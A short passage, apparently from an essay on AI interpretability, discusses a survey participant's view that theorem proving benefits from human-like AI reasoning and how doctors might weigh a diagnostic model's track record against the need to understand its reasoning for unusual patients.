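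One survey participant nonetheless gave "theorem proving" as a use for AI that reasons like people. This makes sense if the participant wanted to understand why a theorem is true, since a valid proof can be too long or strange to teach anyone much.

Medical diagnosis is harder to check. A biopsy can show whether a model was right about a mole, but the doctor must first decide whether to order one. A good record on similar patients may justify relying on the model however it reasons. If the patient is unlike those in the record, the doctor has more reason to ask how the model reached its answer.
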